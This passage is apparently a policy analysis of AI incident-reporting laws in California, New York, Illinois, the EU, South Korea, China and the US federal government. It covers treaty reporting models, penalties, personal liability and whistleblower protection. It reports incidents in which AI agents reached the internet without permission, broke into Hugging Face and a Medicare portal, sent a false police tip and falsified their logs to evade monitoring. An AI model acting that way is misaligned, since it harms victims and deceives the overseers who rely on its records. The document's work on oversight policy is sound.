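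Capability tests address the objection most directly. The Commission can already designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. But a model can only be tested once it is finished, and the developer may run the test. Tests should therefore be able to bring a small model under the rules, but a poor result should rarely be enough to exempt a large one. The EU allows developers to argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced, but they bear the burden of proof, and the Commission won't accept the argument that their safeguards make the model safe.

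Someone also has to update the threshold as training methods improve. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. The California Legislature struck out the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year from 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. When making recommendations, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify who is covered. Revenue is the easiest measure for outsiders to verify, because auditors already check it, but it reveals little about a company's models. All six thresholds depend on the compute used for a single model, which is much harder for outsiders to check.

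## Writing reporting duties into national law

A compute threshold determines which companies have to report, but so far they report only to a state agency, a national ministry or the EU. An international body could not directly require them to report to it as well, because treaties bind the states that join them, not companies. Each state would have to pass a law requiring its companies to file declarations, and its government would then have to forward them to the international body.

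### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches a factory

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, companies already report to a national authority, which reports to the OPCW. Each member state must make the treaty's prohibitions binding on people and companies under its own law, and declare certain chemical plants every year. States must declare the past year's activities involving thiodiglycol and similar chemicals within 90 days of the end of the year. American companies file with the Commerce Department by 28 February, which leaves the government about a month to check and combine the forms before the State Department sends them to the OPCW.

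A state can join a treaty but have no company reports to submit until national law requires companies to file them. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing law until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its rules at the end of 1999, and companies filed their first declarations in 2000.

The American law also exempts companies' confidential business information from public records requests, but explicitly allows the government to give that information to the OPCW. Without that permission, a rule meant to protect companies from competitors could also have kept the data from inspectors.

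An AI treaty could copy most of this. Yearly reporting would suit chips and perhaps training runs, but companies should have only days to report an incident, and governments only days to forward the report.

### What companies must report today

| Law | What companies must report | To whom | First incident report | Can the authority demand records? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | No such power in the act |
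| New York (from 2027) | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Not in the reporting rules, but the office can issue regulations |
| Illinois (from 2027) | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Audit reports, with redactions |
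| EU | Serious incidents; a safety report before release; training details on request | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the Code | Yes, including access to models |
| South Korea | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | No deadline in the act | Yes, if it suspects a violation |
| China | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace regulators and other authorities | 1 to 4 hours for most serious cybersecurity incidents | Yes, for services offered to the public |

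None of the three American states requires companies to declare their chips or training runs. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer that releases a model must publish its release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar details, but not its training compute. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify a large developer's owners, addresses and contacts. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed one, so outsiders will at least know which companies to expect reports from. Under both laws, the statement must also contain "all the information" the authority requires. An ambitious regulator might use this wording to ask for compute figures, though a company could argue that it only has to provide the items listed in the law.

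California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed the same deadline for New York, but the legislature got this shortened to 72 hours and extended the duty to incidents that a company reasonably believes have occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* also starts its 72-hour deadline when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The reasonable-belief standard is an improvement because a company can no longer postpone the deadline by keeping its investigation open. The company would still have some room to argue about when its belief became reasonable.

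A company may know very little after three days. All three states allow it to amend its report when it learns more, but none requires it to, so the only report it files could be almost empty. The EU's four-weekly updates address this problem better. The 24-hour rule lets a developer warn whichever authority is appropriate, such as the local police, but none of the three laws requires that authority to tell the office that collects incident reports. An international body could therefore hear about the most urgent cases late or not at all.

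Large developers must also send these states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months by default. In California the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule", but New York's office must agree to any change. These summaries could alert a government to a dangerous model before its release, but they contain the company's conclusions, not the logs behind them.

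California's act gives no official the power to demand those logs. The attorney general has general powers of investigation, but needs some reason to use them. Illinois relies on auditors. An earlier text of its act, published by the Illinois General Assembly, gives auditors access from 2028 to all the materials they reasonably need and forbids payments that depend on their findings. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform. The audit in that text covers compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which is separate from the section on incident reports. An auditor would therefore check whether the company has a procedure for handling incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported them all.

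The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information and access to models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies that sign the Code also give the AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that this report describes the model and how the company assessed and reduced its risks. An EU official who doubts a report can ask for the evidence behind it, which California officials can't do under their state's act.

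South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for responding to incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The ministry therefore learns how a company manages risk, but it won't necessarily receive a report on each incident.

In China, the 2023 rules on generative AI require a provider that finds illegal content to stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Regulators can also ask about training data and algorithms. The rules don't apply to models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't cover most internal testing. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious incident and most other network operators four hours. But the duty lies with whoever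 runs the affected network, so if a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company's computers, the victim would have to report the incident and might not know whose agents they were.

### Federal reporting in the United States

The United States briefly had a broader reporting duty than any of these states has now. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industry for national defence. Developers of the largest models had to report their current and planned training runs, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power.

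In September 2024, the department proposed to make this a regular duty. Companies would have had to report relevant activities every quarter, including those planned for the next six months, and answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department never finalised the rule, and President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Other governments could hardly rely on data that a president can cut off by revoking an order, so a treaty should require members to put the duty in a statute.

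The federal government has since returned to the subject without making reports compulsory. On 16 October 2026, the agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test "super intelligence", the administration's term for the most advanced AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

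These definitions suit a monitoring system much better than those in the state laws. An incident counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, even if it harms nobody outside the company. But the words "significant" and "uninstructed" will cause arguments. The agencies have left severity scores to later work, so companies must decide for themselves what is "significant". "Uninstructed" excludes actions that an outsider caused by feeding the agent malicious text. An international body would want to know about those too, particularly since a company may not be able to tell at first whether someone had manipulated its agent.

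According to the National Law Review, the agencies advise companies to notify affected organisations, meet their existing legal duties, and then voluntarily share information about incidents and near misses with special centres at NIST and the NSA. The article predicts that these practices will become a benchmark for reasonable care. They may well become one in lawsuits, but a court usually hears about an incident only after someone has found it.

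The White House has taken a harsher tone. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the leaders of Trump's AI task force have warned companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting. For now, no general legal duty backs the task force's demand for prompt reports, although companies that want government contracts may comply anyway.

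Congress has received at least one stronger proposal. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a federal testing programme and hand over code, training data or model weights on request. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported a newer idea from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which would have companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. These disclosures would give governments information that they can't get from chip counts or incident reports.

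### One breach under four definitions

The Hugging Face break-in is a good test of these laws because nobody disputes that it was serious. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials still said it did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI notes that OpenAI did notify the EU.

The wording of California's act explains the first result. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

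- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI arguably did lose control, but again without an injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The act's examples include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which fits the breach well. But the damage was nowhere near the required scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion.
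- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This comes closest, since some of the agents had falsified their logs. The act exempts tests designed to provoke such deception, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption might not apply. Even then, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The New York State Senate's text and the Illinois bill repeat these definitions almost word for word. The breach would not have counted under them either, so their 72-hour deadline would not have applied.

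In Europe, whether this attack had to be reported probably depends on the wording of the Code of Practice. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment, and a lawyer could dispute whether stolen passwords qualify. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which must be reported within five days, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If that period began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, the report was due by 25 July.

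The EU's rules are not clear. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* points out that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, and OpenAI may have reported out of caution. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so in a similar case it could have relied on the AI Act's narrower definition.

Some of the other events of 2026 show how far apart the definitions are. The entries below follow from the wording and are not official decisions:

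| Event | California, New York, Illinois | EU Code | Federal practices (voluntary) | OpenAI's proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission (May) | No | Probably not | Control incident or near miss | No |
| Hugging Face break-in | No | Yes | Control incident | Yes |
| Medicare portal | No | Probably | Control incident | Only if the task was training or evaluation |
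| False tip to Philadelphia police | No | Probably not | Control incident | No |

The last column refers to a change that OpenAI requested after the breach. In a LinkedIn post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked California to require developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face case, but the false police tip bypassed no security control, and the unauthorised internet access in May did not in itself compromise anyone's data. The quoted passage also doesn't mention a duty to report. An amendment would have to add one, or companies would find more incidents without the state learning of them.

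Engadget calls the request a reversal because OpenAI had opposed "the bill" in 2024. The bill it opposed that year was SB 1047, a broader one that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed before he signed SB 53. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have kept the original. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, but only if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Wiener may be right that it would have covered the breach, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach met that condition.

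### What GovAI and Carnegie recommend

In GovAI's September brief, Zaheed Kara starts from the same case and recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. These two changes would do the most to close the gap in the state laws, and legislators could take most of the wording from the federal practices.

Other recommendations cover what happens after the first report. Kara wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI reported the breach in the EU, but EU rules don't require such an investigation. The law should let the authority set the scope of each investigation, because OpenAI chose the period that METR's team examined. Developers would also have to preserve specified data, plan how to fix what went wrong and share the lessons with the rest of the industry,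 and someone would check that they carried out the fixes. Kara also suggests testing legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

The brief also calls for more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers. A victim's report like Hugging Face's would be much more useful if it identified the developer. Agents could include a signed identifier in their internet traffic. An escaped agent might drop the identifier, so developers could also give the authority a confidential list of the servers and accounts their tests use.

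The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, is more favourable to California's approach. It describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify the claims. The report acknowledges that California still has to strengthen its evaluation capacity and ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

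Singer and colleagues are right that a flexible law can produce useful evidence, and that New York and Illinois have already built on this one. But the act contains far more trust than verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives, yet the act gives it no right to see the records behind them. If companies report only what the present definition covers, the office may receive so few reports that it learns little from them. (One member of the writing group now works at that office and another at Anthropic, so some of the expertise behind the report has moved to both sides of the law.)

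### Clauses for a law that feeds an international system

A country that wanted to supply an international body could start from the existing laws, but it would need to add several clauses:

1. **All three declarations.** The law should require companies to declare their computing capacity, their training runs and their incidents in a common format. The American order of 2023 shows that a government can ask for the first two.
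2. **A definition without a minimum of harm.** It should cover control incidents and near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use, and also actions that outsiders provoked.
3. **A deadline from reasonable belief, with compulsory updates.** The company should report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that an incident occurred, and give the dates of the first alert and of its later conclusions.
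4. **A declaration of "none".** A company with no incidents in a quarter should have to say so, and a senior manager should sign the statement. At present, a company that hides an incident simply files nothing. With this clause it would have to make a false statement, which is easier to prove than a failure to notice something.
5. **Records on demand.** Companies should keep logs, saved copies of models and the calculations behind their compute figures for a fixed period. The national authority should be able to request them without first proving a violation, and to ask questions on behalf of the international body.
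6. **No way around the national authority.** California may let developers comply with an equivalent federal rule instead of its own, even if the reports then no longer go to the state. New York has a similar option but requires a copy of every incident report. An international system needs the New York version, so that a change in who collects the reports does not interrupt the supply.
7. **A duty to share abroad.** The authority should have to forward declarations by a deadline, and the confidentiality rules should expressly permit it.

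The last clause is furthest from current law. California may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, and Illinois has a similar list. Neither list includes a foreign government or an international body. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign regulator but would be a weak basis for regular transfers to an international organisation. The US constitution also bars states from making agreements with foreign powers without the consent of Congress, so California could not join a reporting system on its own. The reports would have to go through the federal government, and California is currently allowed, but not required, to send them there.

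California's act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract for military work required secrecy about an incident, the state might never receive a report of it. A federal law that implements a treaty should therefore specify which contracts can justify withholding information and who makes that decision.

The EU is closer to having a usable clause. Its AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries if they have an agreement that protects it adequately. The EU would need to extend this to an international body and turn the permission into a duty. A workable text could be quite short:

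> The national authority shall send each incident report to the international body within five days of receiving it, and each declaration of computing capacity or training runs within 30 days. It may withhold information only where disclosure would seriously harm national security. It shall then state which fields it has withheld and on what ground. The international body shall protect confidential information at least as strictly as the national authority.

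Governments will probably insist on the security exception. They would have to list the fields they withhold, so the international body could count the gaps and ask about them. A government could still keep a report's existence secret, and the body would then need evidence from someone else.

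## Penalties, personal liability and protection for those who report

A signed declaration of "none" deters lying only if the company or the signatory faces a penalty for a false one. Under the AI laws now in force, that penalty would usually be small, while a company that reports honestly may give its opponents in court the evidence they need.

### What a company would pay

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The penalty applies only to large developers and covers unreported incidents and materially false statements about compliance. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for them. A company that has spent billions on training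 but has little revenue could therefore leave an incident unreported without risking a penalty under the act.

New York's law will allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the bill the legislature first passed. South Korea's maximum penalty is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, for ignoring an order to correct a violation.

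The EU can go much further. The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It only has to prove negligence, not intent. It can also fine a company for answering a request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

No fine under any of these laws has become public. New York's law is not yet in force, and the Commission gained its power to fine model providers only in August 2026. The US federal government has demanded that companies report incidents, but it named no sanction and no way of checking compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*.

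The American fines are small compared with the revenue in Anthropic's filing for a share offering in October 2026. The company had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* (2026). It took almost two hours to bring in $1 million at the 2025 rate, and 16 minutes at the rate for the first half of 2026. (US rules require an audit of the annual figures in such a filing, but half-year figures are normally unaudited.) IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, which the company reportedly told investors but which is not among the filing's results. At that rate, or at $65 billion a year, $1 million is about eight minutes of revenue.

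Comparing the fine with revenue understates its size, because most revenue goes on costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), so a $1 million fine would equal a little over two hours of profit. A fine of that size would still hardly influence a decision about a product launch.

The maximum EU fine equals 11 days of revenue for any company whose maximum exceeds the €15 million floor. For a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the amount depends heavily on which year's revenue is used. Three per cent of its 2025 revenue is about $138 million, while three per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, including the reported third quarter, is about $1 billion. If the "preceding" year means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law, the maximum fine for the same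 violation could be seven times as high in a 2027 decision as in a 2026 one.

Private lawsuits can cost more than any of these fines except the EU's. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a case brought by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) lists the settlement among that year's operating costs. The case did not concern incident reports, but the settlement is 1,500 times California's maximum fine. A company's lawyers will worry much more about another such lawsuit than about enforcement by the attorney general.

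### Who signs, and what a prosecutor must prove

Shareholders pay a company's fine, while the manager who decided to leave something out may have moved on by then. Lawmakers in other fields have therefore made individuals liable. Their laws differ in who is responsible and in what has to be proved about that person's state of mind:

| | Who is liable | What must be proved | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
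| Sarbanes-Oxley (US), criminal certificate | Chief executive and chief financial officer | They knew that the report did not meet the legal requirements | $1 million and 10 years in prison; $5 million and 20 years if they certified it wilfully |
| False-statements statute (US) | Anyone who makes the statement | They knew that it was false and that making it was unlawful | 5 years in prison and a fine |
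| Senior managers regime (UK) | The manager responsible for the area | They failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm's violation | Unlimited fine; ban from the industry |
| California's AI act | No individual | – | $1 million, paid by the company |

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to sign two certificates with each annual and quarterly report. In the first, they state that the report contains no material untruth or omission to their knowledge, and that they have set up and evaluated controls to bring important information to their attention. The second certificate carries the criminal penalties.

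Suppose an AI company's chief executive signs a declaration that there were no incidents, although the security team had recorded one a month earlier. Under the criminal part of Sarbanes-Oxley, a prosecutor would have to prove that the chief executive knew about the incident, which can be very hard. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification. All five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in fraud at the company, but Scrushy said they had kept it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

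The British rules for banks are better suited to this problem. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator identifies the manager responsible for that area and has to show that they didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. Not having been told about a problem is a weak defence, because the manager's job includes arranging to be told.

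British regulators have also punished a manager over what his firm told them. In 2019 Barclays sent the Financial Conduct Authority a letter about the relationship between Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley, and Jeffrey Epstein. The authority concluded that the letter contained two misleading statements and that Staley had recklessly approved it. It fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior posts in finance. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the fine to £1.1 million. Someone who approves a false declaration about a training run without checking it would be in a similar position.

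The American false-statements statute does not require an oath or a signature. It covers statements to the federal government, including voluntary reports to NIST or the NSA, but would not normally cover a false report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Silence is generally a crime under the statute only if the person had a legal duty to disclose. The present voluntary federal scheme therefore gives companies a reason to stay silent, since they risk prosecution if they lie in a report but not if they file nothing. If companies were required to declare "none" when they had nothing to report, they could no longer avoid that risk by staying silent.

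In 2022 a US jury convicted Joe Sullivan, who had been Uber's chief security officer, of obstructing the Federal Trade Commission and concealing a felony after he hid a data breach. Hackers had stolen data on 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the commission was investigating an earlier breach at the company. Sullivan had the hackers paid $100,000 and made them sign non-disclosure agreements. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation.

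### Whether certification changed behaviour

Researchers have studied Sarbanes-Oxley for two decades, but they can't isolate the effect of requiring executives to sign certifications of their companies' financial reports. The same act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to assess their internal controls, and it passed just after several executives had been arrested on television.

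Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that companies changed how they inflated their profits. Managers' use of accounting adjustments rose until 2002 and then dropped, while they made more use of changes to the business itself, such as cutting research budgets or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These changes can mislead investors just as well, but every certified figure remains true. AI companies might respond in the same way, for example by moving risky tests to an affiliate whose incidents nobody has to certify.

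Evidence on admitted weaknesses is more discouraging. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct their accounts and whose internal controls had been faulty when they filed the originals. Only a minority had reported the faults at the time, and the share fell over the years. In a follow-up with Wu, they found that companies that had admitted the weakness were more likely to face a class action and lose their managers after the correction than those that had not. The admission may have helped plaintiffs show that managers had known of the problem.

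When Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority surveyed senior managers in 2020, about 95 per cent said the regime was improving behaviour. This is weak evidence, because they were describing their own industry to their own regulator. The regime probably did make firms write down who is responsible for what, which is useful. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the people who shut down the agents' message board and the people who led OpenAI's incident response did not have the same information. If each team leader had to sign a quarterly statement to the chief executive, as many finance chiefs now require from their divisions, somebody would at least have to ask what each team knew.

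Critics say that personal liability produces scapegoats, and the Uber case partly supports them. At Sullivan's sentencing, the judge asked why the company's former chief executive had not been charged. If the law makes only the head of security liable, the chief executive has an incentive to learn as little as possible, and good candidates may turn down the security job. The chief executive should therefore sign the declaration, with the team leaders' statements attached.

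A harder objection is that frightened signatories will let lawyers write the reports. This already happens after hacking attacks. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 lawyers, investigators, insurers and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that law firms often tell investigators to leave out recommendations, and sometimes to write no report at all, because they worry about what a court might order their clients to disclose. The company then learns less about how to prevent the next attack. An authority can partly counter this by asking for specific details that are hard to give vaguely, such as the time of the first alert, but it can't force anyone to write a frank analysis of the cause.

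### When a report becomes evidence

Hoefer describes a conflict over candid reports, which state what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Engineers elsewhere need this information to prevent a repetition, but plaintiffs and prosecutors can use it to prove what the company knew.

The earlier condition for when an omission pays can show how large a problem this is. The gain from silence is now L, the loss from lawsuits and investigations that the company would suffer if it reported. A company that only counts money will report if

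L < p(R + F)

where p is again the chance of discovery, F the fine and R the other losses after discovery. Suppose, with invented figures, that lawsuits would cost $200 million whether the company reports the incident or someone else reveals it, and that the chance of discovery is 20 per cent. With a $1 million fine, silence has an expected cost of about $40 million, and reporting costs $200 million.

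A fine alone would make reporting the cheaper choice only if F exceeded $800 million. Legal protection alone would have to cut the cost of reporting to about $40 million, which would leave most victims without compensation. If the two are combined, each can be more moderate. For example, if protection halves the cost of reporting to $100 million, a fine above $300 million is enough. A fine that large is not possible in California but is possible for a large company in the EU.

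However, the protection has to depend on whether the company reports. If the same law also halved the losses of companies that kept quiet and were caught, the necessary fine would rise from $300 million to $400 million. According to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026), the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 asks Congress for something like a shield for developers against state penalties when third parties use their models unlawfully. A developer would get the shield whether or not it had reported anything, which is a flaw if the aim is to encourage reporting.

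A law can also restrict how a company's report is used while leaving the underlying facts available to plaintiffs. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, nobody can use a company's report to the government as evidence in a lawsuit, or demand the drafts written solely to prepare it, but plaintiffs can still obtain the company's logs and question its engineers. The government may not base regulatory action solely on the report. But if a company fails to report and the government subpoenas the information, officials may pass it to regulators and prosecutors. This is a sensible arrangement for AI incidents, because a company that waits to be asked loses the protection. It reduces L less than full immunity would, since victims may still learn from a report whom to sue, but they keep their right to compensation.

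An older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that share information about digital threats. It was written for organisations defending their networks, and it's unclear how far it would cover a developer explaining how its own agents escaped. Companies also can't be sure the protections will last. Faegre Drinker (2026) warned in September that they would lapse at the end of that month unless Congress acted, and by November the expiry date had moved to December.

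### The White House proposal of November 2026

On 12 November, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get companies to report more. Accounts of the meeting differ on which companies would benefit. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, describes options for encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks "without fear of legal consequences". Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, writes that the task force encouraged regulators not to act against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. In its statement, the task force argued that organisations which "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place" now face a different level of risk.

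Both of these versions protect victims. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني* instead presents the aim as getting AI companies to report serious security incidents. It relays a Bloomberg report based on an unnamed official, who said the task force asked agencies to limit liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer.

Relief for victims would encourage organisations like Hugging Face to come forward, and their reports are the best cross-check on a developer's. But it would do little for the developer whose agents carried out the attack. Relief for developers would encourage them to report too, but a recommendation to federal agencies does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Twelve months is also short, because federal agencies generally have five years to seek civil penalties. Unless the relief covers an incident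 permanently, a company that reports one in 2026 could face a case over it in 2028.

Officials have also sent the opposite message. In October the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible", and raised the possibility of mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the task force, and Shorouk News notes that his agency is preparing possible legal action against AI companies over product safety. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to organise criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, and that task force is also the department's main contact with the White House group, according to National Law Review (2026). A company lawyer would have to assume that anything sent to the White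 House could reach a prosecutor.

The Justice Department's group will also write guidance on prosecutions and on how to judge companies' compliance measures. The group could use that guidance to promise not to prosecute companies that report early and fix the problem, as the department already does for some other corporate crimes. Congressman Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act doesn't resolve the conflict. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says the bill would protect sensitive information and let companies file an incomplete first report within seven days, but would also permit sharing information with law enforcement.

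### Protection for employees

If a company stays silent, an employee can still report. California's act forbids developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act. These employees can sue and ask a court for an immediate order, for example to stop a dismissal. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give those who use it monthly updates on their reports.

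The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a data-centre technician who notices that the company has under-reported its chips. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities, so it would help the technician if declaring chips were compulsory. It may not help someone who reveals an event that the company had no duty to report. State officials say the Hugging Face break-in was such an event. A wider definition of an incident would therefore also protect more employees.

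Protection after the fact is often not enough. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees uncovered 17 per cent, more than the auditors or the securities regulator did. But 82 per cent of the employees whose names were known said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees uncovered 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries.

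California's act offers whistleblowers no reward, and its fines are too small to fund an attractive one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties, but only when these exceed $1 million, so the largest single fine in California would not qualify. If Anthropic were fined the EU maximum, based on its 2025 revenue, the same percentages would give between $14 million and $41 million. This might persuade an engineer with valuable shares in the company to report, though large rewards also attract baseless claims that someone has to investigate.

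Personal liability can help protect people who report by deterring executives from trying to identify them. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, the Barclays chief executive, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter to the bank.

### Penalties and protection for each cause

Deliberate concealment should be treated most harshly, with a fine based on turnover, personal liability for whoever signed the report, and rewards for employees who reveal it. Any protection for the company should end once the authority asks about the event or the reporting deadline passes. Otherwise, a company could wait to see whether it gets caught.

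Higher fines are much less effective against a company that interprets the rule in its own favour. California exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a lawyer's memo will often meet that standard. An authority could let companies ask confidentially whether an event must be reported, answer within a few days, and promise not to penalise anyone who follows the answer. A company that neither asked nor kept a record of its decision would not get this protection.

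Companies that failed to notice an incident should be able to report it late without a fine, if they had monitored properly. Otherwise, a company that searched its old logs, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare break-in, could be fined for reporting what it found. The British "reasonable steps" test suits these cases. Managers would be liable for having no alarms, keeping no logs or ignoring repeated warnings, but not for missing an incident that a careful company could also have missed.

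A fine for late reporting should grow with each day of delay, because a single fine, whatever its size, gives a company that has already missed the deadline no reason to hurry. At an illustrative $1 million a day, OpenAI would have owed at least $29 million for the 29 days or more it took to tell Services Australia. In return, the law should prevent plaintiffs from using honest mistakes in a provisional report against the company if it corrects them promptly.

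If a company's home government also wants to conceal the omission, none of these instruments will work in that country. A foreign regulator with evidence of the omission can still fine the company if it sells in the regulator's market, and the EU bases its maximum fine on worldwide turnover.

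## Using cloud providers as a second reporter

Penalties deter a company from leaving something out only if someone might discover the omission. When a developer rents its chips, the compute provider also records how many the developer used and for how long, for billing. A law could require providers to report their largest customers' use of computing power, and a national authority could then compare those reports with the developers' own declarations. The United States proposed such a requirement for foreign customers in 2024 but never adopted it, and its newest rule on rented chips has a different purpose.

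### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud providers can determine what type of work a customer's chips are doing and how much compute it uses, mostly from information they already have. They don't need to read the customer's data to do either.

| Question | Provider's evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Contract, payment details, company registers | Good for whoever signed, weaker for whoever is behind them |
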